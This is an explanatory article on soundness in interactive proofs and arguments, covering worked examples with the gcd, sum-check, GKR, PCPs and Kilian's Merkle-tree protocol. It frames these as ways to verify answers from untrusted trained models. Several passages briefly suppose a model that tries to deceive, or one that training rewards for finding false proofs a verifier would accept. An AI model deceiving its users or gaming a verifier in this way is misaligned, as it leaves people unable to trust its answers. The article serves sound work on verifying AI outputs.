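# Information-theoretic and computational soundness when the prover is a trained model

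## What does it mean for a proof to be sound, and against whom?

In complexity theory and cryptography, a proof system is a procedure in which one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true. The verifier is weaker than the prover and has no reason to trust it. It could not have worked out the answer alone, or could have done so only with much more computation. A proof system is *sound* if the verifier accepts a false claim with at most some small probability. Cryptographers distinguish two strengths of this guarantee. Information-theoretic soundness, also called statistical soundness, holds against every prover, however much it computes. Computational soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. Both notions date from the 1980s and have a new use now that people ask trained AI models questions whose answers they cannot check.

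*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) begins with a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that average doesn't guarantee that this answer is correct. Asking for an explanation is of limited help, because a model can explain a wrong answer persuasively or fail to justify a right one. The student needs a proof that a simple, trusted program can check.

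Checking the proof must also take little computation. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in cloud computing, where a client sends a computation to a server, receives the output with a proof, and wants to check the proof with far less effort than the computation took. If checking took as much effort, the client could run the computation itself.

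### An example: the greatest common divisor

Suppose a user asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both. The model claims that gcd(212, 159) = 53. As its proof it sends the two coefficients in this equation:

1·212 − 1·159 = 53

The verifier, a program of a few lines, checks that the equation holds, that 53 divides 212, and that 53 divides 159. It accepts if all three checks pass. The example comes from Amit and colleagues, who count two multiplications, one addition and two remainders in these checks. For large numbers, this is less work than computing the divisor from scratch.

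These checks are enough to prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. The two divisions show that 53 divides both numbers. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger, since any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 1·212 − 1·159, which is 53. The equation is an instance of Bézout's identity, and the two numbers that the model sends are called Bézout coefficients.

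Now suppose the model gives 1 as the answer. Both division checks pass, because 1 divides everything. But the model also has to supply whole numbers a and b with 212a + 159b = 1. The answer fails this check because 212 and 159 are both multiples of 53, so 212a + 159b is always a multiple of 53 and can't equal 1.

The false answer 106 fails for a different reason. It satisfies the equation, since 2·212 − 2·159 = 106, and it divides 212, but it does not divide 159. The model cannot fix this by sending other coefficients, because the division doesn't use them. Every false answer fails at least one check. One that is not a common divisor fails a division, and any other is a common divisor smaller than 53, so it is not a multiple of 53 and no coefficients satisfy the equation.

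This reasoning doesn't depend on who or what sends the proof. A random number generator and a superintelligent model would both fail to prove a false answer, because no acceptable proof of one exists.

### Completeness and soundness error

*Completeness* means that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover, one that follows the protocol. A cheating prover tries to get a false claim accepted, and the *soundness error*, usually written s, is the highest probability that any such prover succeeds in one run. The verifier for the greatest common divisor has perfect completeness and s = 0.

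Soundness and completeness are useful only together, because a verifier that rejects everything has a soundness error of 0 and one that accepts everything has perfect completeness. A rejection also doesn't show that the answer was wrong, because a model may have the right divisor but get the coefficients wrong.

In most interactive proofs s is small but not zero, because the verifier relies on random choices. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) gives an example in which the verifier asks a question whose answer it already knows. The example uses arithmetic modulo m, which keeps only the remainder after division by m. Modulo 7, the squares of the numbers 1 to 6 are 1, 2 and 4, so 3, 5 and 6 are not squares. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a square modulo 7. The verifier picks a random r between 1 and 6 and secretly tosses a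 coin. It sends r² modulo 7 if the coin lands heads and 3r² modulo 7 if it lands tails. The prover must then say which way the coin landed.

If the claim is true, a prover that can recognise squares always succeeds, because heads always produces a square and tails never does. Suppose instead that the claim is "2 is not a square", which is false modulo 7. Heads then produces 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, and tails produces 2·1, 2·2 or 2·4, which are 2, 4 and 1 modulo 7, also with equal probability. The message gives the prover no information about the toss, so it guesses right half the time, however much computing power it has. One toss gives a soundness error of 1/2, and forty independent tosses give 2^−40, about one in a trillion.

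With a modulus of 7, anyone can list the squares, so the exercise is pointless. It becomes useful when the modulus is very large and the verifier does not know its prime factors. Goldwasser and colleagues noted that there was then no known efficient way to tell squares from non-squares, so a stronger prover could help the verifier.

The probability that an accepted answer is wrong depends on both s and how often the prover makes false claims. Suppose a verifier has s = 0.1 and a model answers 1,000 questions, 900 falsely and 100 correctly with good proofs. On average the verifier may accept up to 90 false answers along with the 100 true ones, so almost half of what it accepts could be false. With s = 2^−40, the chance that it accepts any of the 900 false answers is below one in a billion. These bounds assume one run per question. If a user lets the model try again after every rejection, s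 has to be multiplied by the number of tries.

### Interactive proofs and arguments

Both kinds of soundness limit the probability that the verifier V accepts a false claim. They differ in the provers that they cover.

| | Interactive proof | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of soundness | Information-theoretic | Computational |
| Condition | For every false claim and every prover P, Pr[V accepts] ≤ s | For every false claim and every prover P that runs in polynomial time, Pr[V accepts] ≤ negl(λ) |

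Here λ is the security parameter and negl(λ) stands for a negligible function of it. These terms need some unpacking.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, the length of its input. Woodcock and colleagues describe this as time that is "a simple function of the length of the input", which conveys the idea but is a little loose, since 2^n is also a simple function and the definition excludes it. Doubling the input length multiplies n³ steps by eight, while adding a single bit doubles 2^n steps. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for what is feasible.

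The *security parameter* is the number that sets how much work it takes to break a cryptographic scheme. A value of 128 means that an attack takes about 2^128 steps. Raising it adds a little work for those who follow the protocol and, if the underlying assumption is right, an enormous amount for an attacker.

A probability is *negligible* if, as the security parameter λ grows, it eventually falls below one over any polynomial and stays there. For example, 2^−λ is negligible. It is larger than 1/λ^10 at λ = 32 (2^−32 against 2^−50) but smaller at λ = 64 (2^−64 against 2^−60), and the ratio between them keeps growing after that. The standard is this strict because a polynomial-time attacker can repeat an attack only polynomially many times, and a negligible chance multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible.

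An argument differs from a proof in restricting the prover, not in the size of the error bound. The original definition of a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues also required a negligible error, meaning one below 1/n^k for every k, where n is the length of the claim. Restricting the prover changes what soundness depends on. When a model falsely claims that gcd(212, 159) = 1, no acceptable proof exists. In a typical argument, acceptable proofs of false claims do exist, and the verifier relies on their being too hard to find.

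Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020), in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, isolate this feature in what they call interactive puzzles. One such puzzle uses a function f that rearranges the strings of n bits and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The challenger picks a random n-bit string y and asks for the x with f(x) = y. Such an x always exists, and an attacker with unlimited time can find it by trying all 2^n strings. If functions of this kind exist, which nobody has proved, a polynomial-time attacker succeeds with only negligible probability.

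The restriction also has a technical drawback. Repeating an interactive proof reduces its error exponentially, as the forty coin tosses did. Damgård and Pfitzmann (1997), in *Sequential Iteration of Interactive Arguments and an Efficient Zero-Knowledge Argument for NP*, found that arguments behave in a more complex way under repetition.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In the same year, László Babai independently defined Arthur–Merlin games, a close relative in which the prover sees all the verifier's coin tosses (which would make the test with squares useless). Arguments go back to *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, 1988), which unified several earlier models and gave a protocol that is safe as long as the prover cannot factor a large integer, or solve a comparable problem, while the protocol is running. The word "argument"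 appeared in print slightly later. *Sorting out zero-knowledge* (Brassard and Crépeau, 1990) used it more broadly than cryptographers do today, for any protocol in which the verifier's confidence rests on an assumption, even a physical one, such as two provers being unable to communicate.

### The honest prover and the cheating prover

The phrase "a prover with unlimited computing power" causes confusion because the definitions involve two kinds of prover. Completeness concerns the honest prover, and the computing power it needs to get a true claim accepted determines whether the protocol is practical to run. Soundness depends on how much computing power a cheating prover can have before the guarantee fails.

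An honest prover can need far less computing power than the cheating provers against which a proof is sound. For the greatest common divisor, the honest prover runs Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. Dividing 212 by 159 leaves 53, and dividing 159 by 53 leaves nothing, so the divisor is 53. The first step also gives the proof, 53 = 212 − 159. A phone can do this for numbers with thousands of digits, yet soundness holds against a cheating prover of any strength. In the test with squares, the honest prover has a harder job because it must recognise squares modulo a large number, though it can do so quickly if it knows the prime factors. Goldwasser and colleagues treated the power of honest and cheating provers separately from the start. They let the prover have infinite power in the general definition, and introduced separate notation for interactive proofs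 whose honest prover runs within a given time.

Information-theoretic soundness is relevant to real models even though their computing power is finite, because a finite model can be the honest prover in a protocol with this kind of soundness. Amit and colleagues, for example, trained a small model to supply Bézout coefficients with its answers. Limiting the cheating prover's computing power does not by itself reduce the honest prover's work. It may allow a protocol that requires less computation, but somebody still has to design one.

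Soundness is a property of the verifier, not of the model. Amit and colleagues make this explicit and measure the model separately, by how often it gives an answer and then proves it. The soundness of an interactive proof holds against every prover, including a model that makes an arithmetic mistake, one whose training rewarded it for sounding convincing, and one that is trying to deceive. The user does not have to find out which kind of model is answering. In an argument, the prover's motives are also irrelevant, but its capabilities matter, because the guarantee does not cover a prover that exceeds the assumed computational limit, even if its intentions are good.

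The user does have to trust the verifier. Amit and colleagues have in mind a simple program in a trustworthy environment, with a human-made proof that its soundness error is small. A verifier that is itself a trained model comes with no such proof. The program must also check the claim that the user cares about, and its random choices must be unpredictable. Goldwasser and colleagues observed that the prover can be unknown and untrusted, as long as the verifier's own coin tosses can be trusted. A prover that could predict those tosses would pass the test with squares every time, whether the claim was true or false.

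## What can a weak verifier check if the prover may have unlimited computing power?

The check for the greatest common divisor relies on a special fact about divisors, and most computations have no similar fact to use. The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan designed around 1990, is far more general. It lets a verifier confirm the total of a sum with billions of terms while doing little more than evaluating one formula at one random point. The protocol is sound against every prover, and the general-purpose protocols described below build on it.

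### Sum-check on a small example

The protocol works in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by 0) without leaving the set. The numbers 0 to 100 with arithmetic modulo 101 form such a field, because 101 is prime. Take the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁

and add up its values at the four points where both variables are 0 or 1. The values are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the true sum is 3. Anyone can add four numbers, but with 30 variables there would be 2^30 points, more than a billion.

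*On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2017) gives the general protocol, which removes one variable per round. In the example, the protocol runs as follows.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 3. It leaves the first variable open, adds over the second, and sends the result: g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 2X = 3X.
2. The verifier puts 0 and 1 into 3X and adds the results. It gets 0 + 3 = 3, which matches the claim. It then draws a random number from the field, say 5, and sends it to the prover. Since 3·5 = 15, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 15.
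3. The prover sends g(5, X) = 5X + 5.
4. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 15, and they do, since 5 + 10 = 15. It draws a second random number, say 7. Since 5·7 + 5 = 40, the remaining claim is that g(5, 7) = 40.
5. The verifier computes g(5, 7) = 5·7 + 5 = 40 itself and accepts.

The verifier has evaluated g only once, at a point that is not even among the four in the sum.

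### What happens when the prover claims 4

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. It can't send 3X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so it has to send a different polynomial. The verifier accepts only polynomials of degree at most 1, since neither variable appears in g to a higher power. The prover could send 4X, which passes the first check because 0 + 4 = 4.

Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and 4X meets 3X only at 0. If the verifier draws 0, the remaining claim is true and the prover can finish honestly. If the verifier draws 5, the prover has to show that the value is 20, when it is actually 15. To do so, it must send another false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 20, such as 10X + 5, which meets the true polynomial 5X + 5 only at 0. If the verifier then draws 7, the prover's polynomial gives 75, but the verifier computes g(5, 7) = 40 and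 rejects.

In each of the two rounds, at most one of the 101 numbers lets a cheating prover escape detection, so the soundness error is at most 1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101, or about 2%. For a polynomial with m variables and degree at most d in each, over a field with |F| elements, the same reasoning bounds the error by m·d/|F|, because two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. A larger field lowers this bound. With 30 variables, degree 2 and a field of 2^61 − 1 elements, the error is below 2^−55.

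The prover can choose one number that will let its false claim pass if the verifier draws it. To choose 5, it sends 59X + 23 in the first round. The values at 0 and 1 are 23 and 82, which add up to 105, or 4 modulo 101. At X = 5 the polynomial equals 15 modulo 101, as does the true polynomial, 3X. But the verifier draws its number only after receiving the message, and it is no more likely to draw 5 than any other number. The best cheating strategy takes a few lines of algebra to find and succeeds with probability 201/10,201, slightly below 2/101. A prover with unlimited computing power can do no better, because no other line agrees with the true one at two points and no computation can reveal a random number that the verifier has yet to draw.

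Unlike the test with squares, sum-check needs no secret coin toss. The verifier can send each random number openly as soon as it is drawn, but soundness requires the prover to send its polynomial for that round first.

The honest prover does much more work than the verifier. By Goldreich's count, the prover evaluates the polynomial at (d + 1)·2^(m−i) points in round i, for a total of just under (d + 1)·2^m. For degree 2, this is only about three times the work of computing the sum directly. Expressing an interesting computation as a sum of manageable size is the hard part.

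### Every problem that needs only polynomial memory

Logical formulas can be translated into polynomials. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "a and b" becomes ab and "not a" becomes 1 − a. The formula "x₁ and not x₂" becomes x₁(1 − x₂), which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up this polynomial over all combinations of 0 and 1 counts the combinations that satisfy the formula. A prover can therefore use sum-check to prove how many solutions a formula has. Nobody knows a short written proof for claims of this kind in general.

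Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input length, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. The class of problems with interactive proofs is called IP, and the theorem is IP = PSPACE.

The equation also means that every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE. Goldreich and Håstad (1997), in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proofs with Bounded Communication*, explain this by treating the conversation as a game tree. A computer can calculate the prover's best chance of acceptance by averaging over the verifier's random messages at the verifier's turns and taking the reply with the highest chance of acceptance at the prover's turns. It can work through the tree one branch at a time, reusing the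 same memory, so the best possible cheating prover needs only polynomial memory and a great deal of time, and computing power beyond that gives it no further advantage.

Some protocols that are sound against an unlimited prover would be impossible for a model to run, because even the honest prover needs too much computation. According to MIT's lecture notes *GKR Protocol* (2026), the honest prover in Shamir's protocol takes at least 2^(S·log T) steps to prove a computation that uses S bits of memory and T steps. For 100 bits of memory and about a million steps, this gives 2^2000, a number with 603 digits, although an ordinary computer would finish the original computation in a moment. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) note in *Delegating Computation* that the honest provers in earlier protocols took more than polynomial time even on problems that need only logarithmic memory.

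### Honest provers that can do the work

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum first published their alternative, *doubly efficient* protocols, in 2008. In these protocols, the honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier needs much less time than the computation itself. A cheating prover may still have unlimited computing power.

Some problems have very simple doubly efficient proofs. Suppose a model searches a network of 1,000 people for five who all know each other. If it finds such a group, it can list the five, and the verifier checks ten pairs. If its answer is that no such group exists, it has no comparable list to give. For this second case, Goldreich describes a proof that expresses the claim through a polynomial with one term for every ordered choice of five people, or 10^15 terms here, and applies sum-check. The verifier's work is almost linear in the size of the network, and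 the honest prover's work is polynomial as long as the group size stays fixed.

The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, usually abbreviated to GKR, handles computations of many kinds. It describes the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two values into one. The circuit has S gates, its input has n bits, and its depth D is the number of layers between input and output. The bounds are these:

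- The honest prover runs in time poly(S), meaning some fixed power of S.
- The verifier runs in time of about n + D·polylog(S), where polylog(S) means some fixed power of the logarithm of S.

These bounds are from MIT's notes and omit logarithmic factors in n. The theorem in the 2017 paper gives a somewhat looser bound for the verifier, n·poly(D, log S). The protocol has perfect completeness and a soundness error of 1/2, which repetition can make arbitrarily small.

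A naive version of the protocol guarantees only a small chance of catching a cheating prover. The verifier asks for the two values that feed the output gate and checks that they produce the claimed output. If the output is false, at least one of the two values must be false too. The verifier guesses which one, asks for the two values that feed that gate, and continues down to the input, which it knows. It is certain to catch the prover only if it guesses right at every layer, so for a circuit of depth D the guaranteed chance is 2^−D. At depth 20 this is about one in a million.

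GKR avoids the guessing by checking a whole layer at once. The prover treats the values in layer i as points on a single low-degree polynomial Vᵢ, called the low-degree extension of the layer. If even one gate value is wrong, the polynomial changes at almost every point of a large field, so a random point is likely to expose the error. The layers are connected by the equation

Vᵢ(z) = Σ [addᵢ(z, u, v)·(Vᵢ₊₁(u) + Vᵢ₊₁(v)) + multᵢ(z, u, v)·Vᵢ₊₁(u)·Vᵢ₊₁(v)]

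The sum runs over all pairs of gates u and v in the next layer down. If z is a gate, addᵢ(z, u, v) is 1 when z adds the outputs of u and v, and 0 otherwise. The function multᵢ does the same for multiplication. Both functions extend to polynomials, so the equation also holds at random points z that don't correspond to any gate.

The right-hand side is a sum that sum-check can handle. Sum-check turns a claim about one layer into claims about two random points in the next. The verifier reuses the same random numbers for both claims, so both lead to the same two points in the following layer and the number of claims doesn't double each time. After D rounds of this, only claims about the input remain, and the verifier checks them itself in about n time.

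The verifier's work grows with the circuit's depth because the verifier starts out knowing only the input and the claimed output, and it works through the layers between them one at a time, with one round of sum-checks for each. Depth measures how much of a computation has to happen in sequence. A circuit that adds a million numbers in pairs, then repeatedly adds the results in pairs, needs about 20 layers of additions. One that keeps a running total needs about a million. Both perform about the same number of additions, but the verifier saves a lot of work on the first and hardly any on the second. MIT estimates that the proof for a circuit with 2^20 gates and depth 20 is a few kilobytes long. Some computations, such as applying a scrambling function a million times to its own output, have no known shallow circuit.

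GKR also requires the circuit to be regular. The verifier has no time to read a large circuit, so it must be able to work out the wiring from a short description. Formally, a program with only logarithmic memory must be able to generate the circuit. For irregular circuits, Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier process the circuit in advance, in poly(S) time, and keep a short summary. The verifier can use each summary for only one proof, because reusing it would break soundness.

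Later work replaced the limit on circuit depth with a limit on memory. In 2016, Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum found doubly efficient proofs for polynomial-time computations that use less than about √n memory. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) extends this line of work to computations with polynomial memory and up to n^O(√(log n / log log n)) steps, slightly more than polynomial, when the verifier may take any polynomial amount of time. The honest prover takes T·poly(n) steps for a computation of T steps. All of these protocols need a complete mathematical description of the task, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that they do not carry over directly to tasks that depend on an oracle such as human judgement.

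### Models that learn to prove their answers

Unlike the honest prover in the protocols above, which somebody programmed, a model prover has to learn the role. Amit and colleagues make the clearest case for requiring soundness against all provers while the model is learning.

People write the verifier and prove that its soundness error s is small, even against a prover that has read the verifier's code. The model's *verifiability* is the probability that it gives an answer and then convinces the verifier, averaged over some distribution of questions. Training affects only the verifiability, so if training goes badly, or the questions differ from those in the training data, the verifier rejects more answers but doesn't become easier to fool.

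A model with verifiability β also answers at least a fraction β − s of the questions correctly. This is because an accepted answer is either correct or false, and the chance that the model gives a false answer and the verifier accepts it is at most s. Paradise (2026) sets a version of this as an exercise in *Self-Proving Models*.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor with a transformer of 6.3 million parameters and whole numbers up to 10,000. They tried three ways of training it:

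- *Transcript learning* trains the model to imitate complete conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier.
- *Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* lets the model produce its own conversations, keeps those that the verifier accepts, and trains on them. Amit and colleagues applied it after transcript learning.
- *Annotated transcript learning* adds intermediate steps of the calculation to the conversations that the model imitates.

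| Training | Correct answers | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The verifier for this task has a soundness error of 0, so every answer it accepted was correct. After plain transcript learning, the model answered another 38.5% of the questions correctly but failed to prove those answers. With annotations, this share fell to 2.6%. Learning to prove its answers lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point.

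The strong form of soundness is especially useful when a model is trained with verifier feedback, because this training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. If the verifier would accept some false proofs, the model might find one, and training would then teach it to produce more. The developers would need some reason to believe that training could not find such proofs. With a soundness error of 0, none exist, so the developers can train against the verifier as hard as they like.

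The experiment is small, but it shows that a model can learn the role of the prover. It does not show for which harder tasks someone can write a suitable verifier, which Amit and colleagues place outside their scope. They note that doubly efficient protocols suit their method well, because the honest prover needs little enough computation to generate the training conversations. They also prove that transcript learning works under certain assumptions, including a concavity condition that real networks do not generally meet. In their theorem, the number of training examples that guarantees success grows with the square of the number of tokens the prover sends.

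Formal mathematics is the non-interactive case. A model writes a proof in Lean, Coq or Metamath, languages in which a program can check every step, and sends it as a single message to a verifier that uses no randomness. Amit and colleagues count such models as self-proving. The soundness error is 0 if the checker is correct and its logical rules are consistent. A bug in the checker could let a false theorem pass, and a strong prover would be better at finding the bug than a weak one. The verifier also has to read the whole proof, which can be very long.

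### How short and how fast can these proofs be?

Interaction can shorten a proof, but only by a limited amount. The limits matter most for NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. The hardest problems in NP, such as deciding whether a set of logical conditions has a solution, are called NP-complete. A prover can always send the solution itself, and the question is whether it can convince the verifier with far fewer bits.

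Goldreich and Håstad use the game tree, the tree of all possible conversations between prover and verifier, to show that a very short interactive proof would give a fast algorithm. If the conversation has only c bits, the tree contains about 2^c conversations. A computer can go through them all, estimate the best prover's chance of success from a sample of the verifier's coin tosses, and so decide the question without a prover. Most theorists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm, so they would not expect these problems to have very short interactive proofs.

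If only the prover's bits count, it matters whether the verifier's coins are public. In the test with squares, the prover sends just one bit per toss for a seemingly hard problem, but that test depends on a secret coin. For secret coins, Goldreich and Håstad's result is weaker and does not limit proofs for NP problems, because its algorithm may query an oracle that solves them. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002), in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, closed much of this gap by showing that if a prover could send very few bits to prove that a solution exists, there would also be short interactive proofs that no solution exists.

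The table lists the bounds and their conditions. NP = coNP would mean that whenever an NP problem has no solution, a short written proof can show this. AM is the class of problems with interactive proofs that take a constant number of rounds.

| Condition on the interactive proof | Consequence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides together send c bits | A randomised algorithm solves the problem in time 2^O(c)·poly(n) | Goldreich and Håstad |
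| Public coins, and the prover sends c bits | A randomised algorithm solves it in time 2^O(c·log c)·poly(n) | Goldreich and Håstad |
| Secret coins allowed, and the prover sends c bits | The same time bound, but the algorithm needs an NP oracle | Goldreich and Håstad |
| NP-complete problem, constant number of rounds, and the prover sends O(log n) bits | coNP ⊆ AM | Goldreich and colleagues |
| NP-complete problem, and the prover sends polylog(n) bits | coNP lies in a version of AM that allows slightly more than polynomial time | Goldreich and colleagues |
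| NP-complete problem, perfect completeness, and the prover sends O(log n) bits | NP = coNP | Goldreich and colleagues |

No one has shown that these consequences are false for NP-complete problems, so the bounds are strong evidence, but not proof, that such short protocols do not exist. The bounds do not apply to arguments. But if a proof must hold against every prover, they imply that a model that has found a large solution to a hard search problem will probably have to send something close to the whole solution.

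Ordinary long computations face a different limit, on memory. Goldreich shows that if a problem has a doubly efficient proof with an almost-linear-time verifier, it can be solved in almost linear memory. Such a verifier has time for only an almost linear number of messages and coin tosses. A computer can therefore try all possible conversations one after another in about that much memory and calculate the best prover's chance of convincing the verifier. The argument relies on soundness against every prover, because even the best possible replies must fail when the claim is false.

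If every polynomial-time computation had a proof this fast to check, then all of them, even those that take n^10 steps, could run in memory only slightly larger than their input. No general method for saving that much memory is known, and finding one would be very surprising. Known protocols are still far from this limit. The 2016 protocol handles polynomial-time computations that use up to about √n memory, and Goldreich lists as an open problem whether doubly efficient proofs exist for all those that use linear memory.

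## What is gained by assuming that the prover's computing power is limited?

The limits on short proofs apply only when a proof has to hold against every prover. Kilian (1992), in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*, avoided them with a protocol that lets a prover convince a verifier of any NP statement by sending two short messages, even if the solution is very long. The verifier has to assume that the prover cannot find two different inputs to which a hash function gives the same output (a collision).

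### Proofs that need checking in only a few places

If one line of a million-line restaurant bill is wrong, a diner who checks ten random lines has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the mistake. Woodcock and colleagues use such a bill, borrowed from an article in *Quanta* magazine, to introduce a theorem from 1992. According to the theorem, the bill can always be rewritten so that a few random checks are enough, and the same holds for any computation and any mathematical proof.

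The rewritten version is a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP. An honest prover with a true claim can write a string of symbols that passes every check. If the claim is false, every string fails a random check with at least some fixed probability, such as one half. With one half, the chance that a false claim passes 42 independent checks is at most 2^−42.

*On the works of Avi Wigderson* (Barak, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to proofs with two provers who cannot communicate. The verifier asks each prover one question and compares the answers. For a computation of T steps, the length of the questions grows only with log T, so the number of possible questions is at most a fixed power of T. Each prover can therefore write down all its answers in advance, and the verifier can look up one entry in each list. Written lists keep the property that makes two provers useful,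 because an entry cannot depend on what the verifier looks up elsewhere. But the lists are long. With a million steps and 40-bit questions, each has about a trillion entries.

Extra computing power does not help a prover cheat with a PCP, as long as the prover has to fix the string before the verifier chooses which positions to read. But the verifier can't receive a billion symbols just to read a few hundred of them. If it asks only for the symbols at its chosen positions, the prover can make up symbols that pass the check. So the prover needs a way to fix the whole string without sending it.

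### Hash functions and hash trees

A short message that fixes a longer one in advance is called a *commitment*. Kilian's protocol makes one with a hash function, which turns a long input into a short output. A toy version takes two numbers modulo 101 and returns one:

h(x, y) = 3x + 5y modulo 101

Suppose the prover wants to commit to the numbers 7, 2, 4 and 9. It hashes them in pairs, which gives h(7, 2) = 31 and h(4, 9) = 57, and then hashes the results, which gives h(31, 57) = 75. These values form a *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, and the last one, 75, is its root. The prover sends only the root.

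Later the verifier asks for the third number. The prover sends 4, along with 9 and 31, which the verifier needs to recompute the root. The verifier computes h(4, 9) = 57 and h(31, 57) = 75 and compares the result with the root it already has. This is called opening a position. An opening requires one extra value for each level of the tree, so doubling the length of the string adds one value.

The toy function gives no protection, because the prover can also open the third number as 5. It sends 69 in place of 9, and the verifier computes h(5, 69) = 57, since 15 + 345 leaves a remainder of 57. The rest of the check passes as before. This works because the pairs (4, 9) and (5, 69) are a collision, meaning that they have the same hash.

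Two different openings of the same position always reveal a hash collision. They start from different symbols but end at the same root, so at some step along the path they must contain different inputs that hash to the same output.

A hash function is *collision-resistant* if no polynomial-time algorithm can find a collision with more than negligible probability. Real trees use functions such as SHA-256, which here maps 64 bytes to 32. Collisions must exist, because there are 2^512 possible inputs and only 2^256 outputs. The general way to find one is to hash inputs until two outputs match. After t attempts there are about t²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−256 if the function behaves like a random one. The search therefore takes about 2^128 attempts.

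The formal definition uses a function drawn at random from a large family. For any single function, there is a short program that prints a collision, even if nobody knows which program it is. Drawing the function at random defeats such programs, because a program written before the draw cannot contain a collision for every function in the family.

### Kilian's protocol

*Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* (Chiesa, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes the protocol in four messages. The sizes below are for a PCP of 2^30 symbols (just over a billion) and 32-byte hashes.

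1. The verifier picks a hash function and sends its description.
2. The prover writes the PCP, hashes each symbol, builds the tree and sends the root. This takes about two billion hash computations, but the message is 32 bytes long.
3. The verifier tosses coins to choose random positions in the PCP and sends the result.
4. The prover opens those positions. For each one it sends the symbol and 30 hashes, one per level of the tree, which makes 960 bytes of hashes.

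The verifier accepts if every opening leads to the root and the symbols pass the PCP check.

Suppose one check reads ten positions and has an error of 1/2. Forty-two checks then read 420 positions, and the prover sends about 403,000 bytes of hashes. At one byte per symbol, the whole PCP would be more than a gigabyte. The verifier computes about 13,000 hashes, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. If the PCP were a thousand times longer, each opening would grow from 960 to 1,280 bytes, and the root would stay at 32 bytes.

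The limit on the prover's computing power matters between the second message and the fourth. The prover has sent a root that is meant to fix the PCP, but many other strings have the same root. A prover with unlimited computing power could send any 32 bytes as the root, wait for the positions, and choose symbols that pass the check. It could then search for hashes that lead from these symbols to the root. It can choose thousands of hashes freely, so suitable ones almost certainly exist, and the verifier would accept a false claim.

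A prover that can find collisions has an easier way to cheat. It can prepare two openings for some positions in advance and use whichever suits the verifier's questions, as with 4 and 5 in the toy tree. In both cases the prover chooses its answers after seeing the questions, and the PCP is not sound against a prover that can do this.

### From a successful cheat to a collision

To show that the protocol is sound, cryptographers turn any successful cheating prover into an algorithm that finds collisions. If no efficient algorithm finds collisions, no efficient prover can cheat. Kilian gave only an informal analysis. The most precise one is by Chiesa, Dall’Agnol and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling the Security of Kilian’s Protocol*, and the main steps are these:

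1. Run the cheating prover until it has sent the root, and save its state.
2. Send it random positions and write down every symbol that it opens correctly. Then restore the saved state and send new positions. Do this N times.
3. If the prover ever opens the same position in two ways, the two openings reveal a collision.
4. If it never does, its answers all come from a single string, which the algorithm has now pieced together. The claim is false, so this string passes the PCP check only with small probability, and the prover can do little better.

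Restoring a saved state is called *rewinding*. It gives the algorithm an advantage over the verifier, which sees answers to only one set of questions.

The pieced-together string may have gaps. Take a position that the prover opens correctly in a fraction δ of runs. The probability that it stays blank for N runs and then comes up in the real one is δ(1 − δ)^N, which is less than 1/N for any δ. For a PCP of ℓ symbols, the gaps therefore add at most ℓ/N to the error. The total soundness error is at most

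s_PCP + c + ℓ/N

Here s_PCP is the soundness error of the PCP, and c is the highest probability that an algorithm running for about N times as long as the cheating prover can find a collision.

The factor N means that the hashes must be longer. *On the Security of Succinct Interactive Arguments from Vector Commitments* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a PCP that has 2^30 symbols and an error of 2^−42. The goal is a total error of 2^−40 against provers that take 2^60 steps. To keep ℓ/N down to 2^−42, the prover has to run about 2^72 times, and with a constant factor from the proof, the collision finder takes 2^134 steps. If t steps find a collision with probability t²/2^λ, where λ is the length of the hash in bits, the hashes must be 309 bits long. The 32-byte hashes in the example above have only 256 bits. For that length, the same formula with the best choice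 of N guarantees an error of about 2^−23, or one in nine million.

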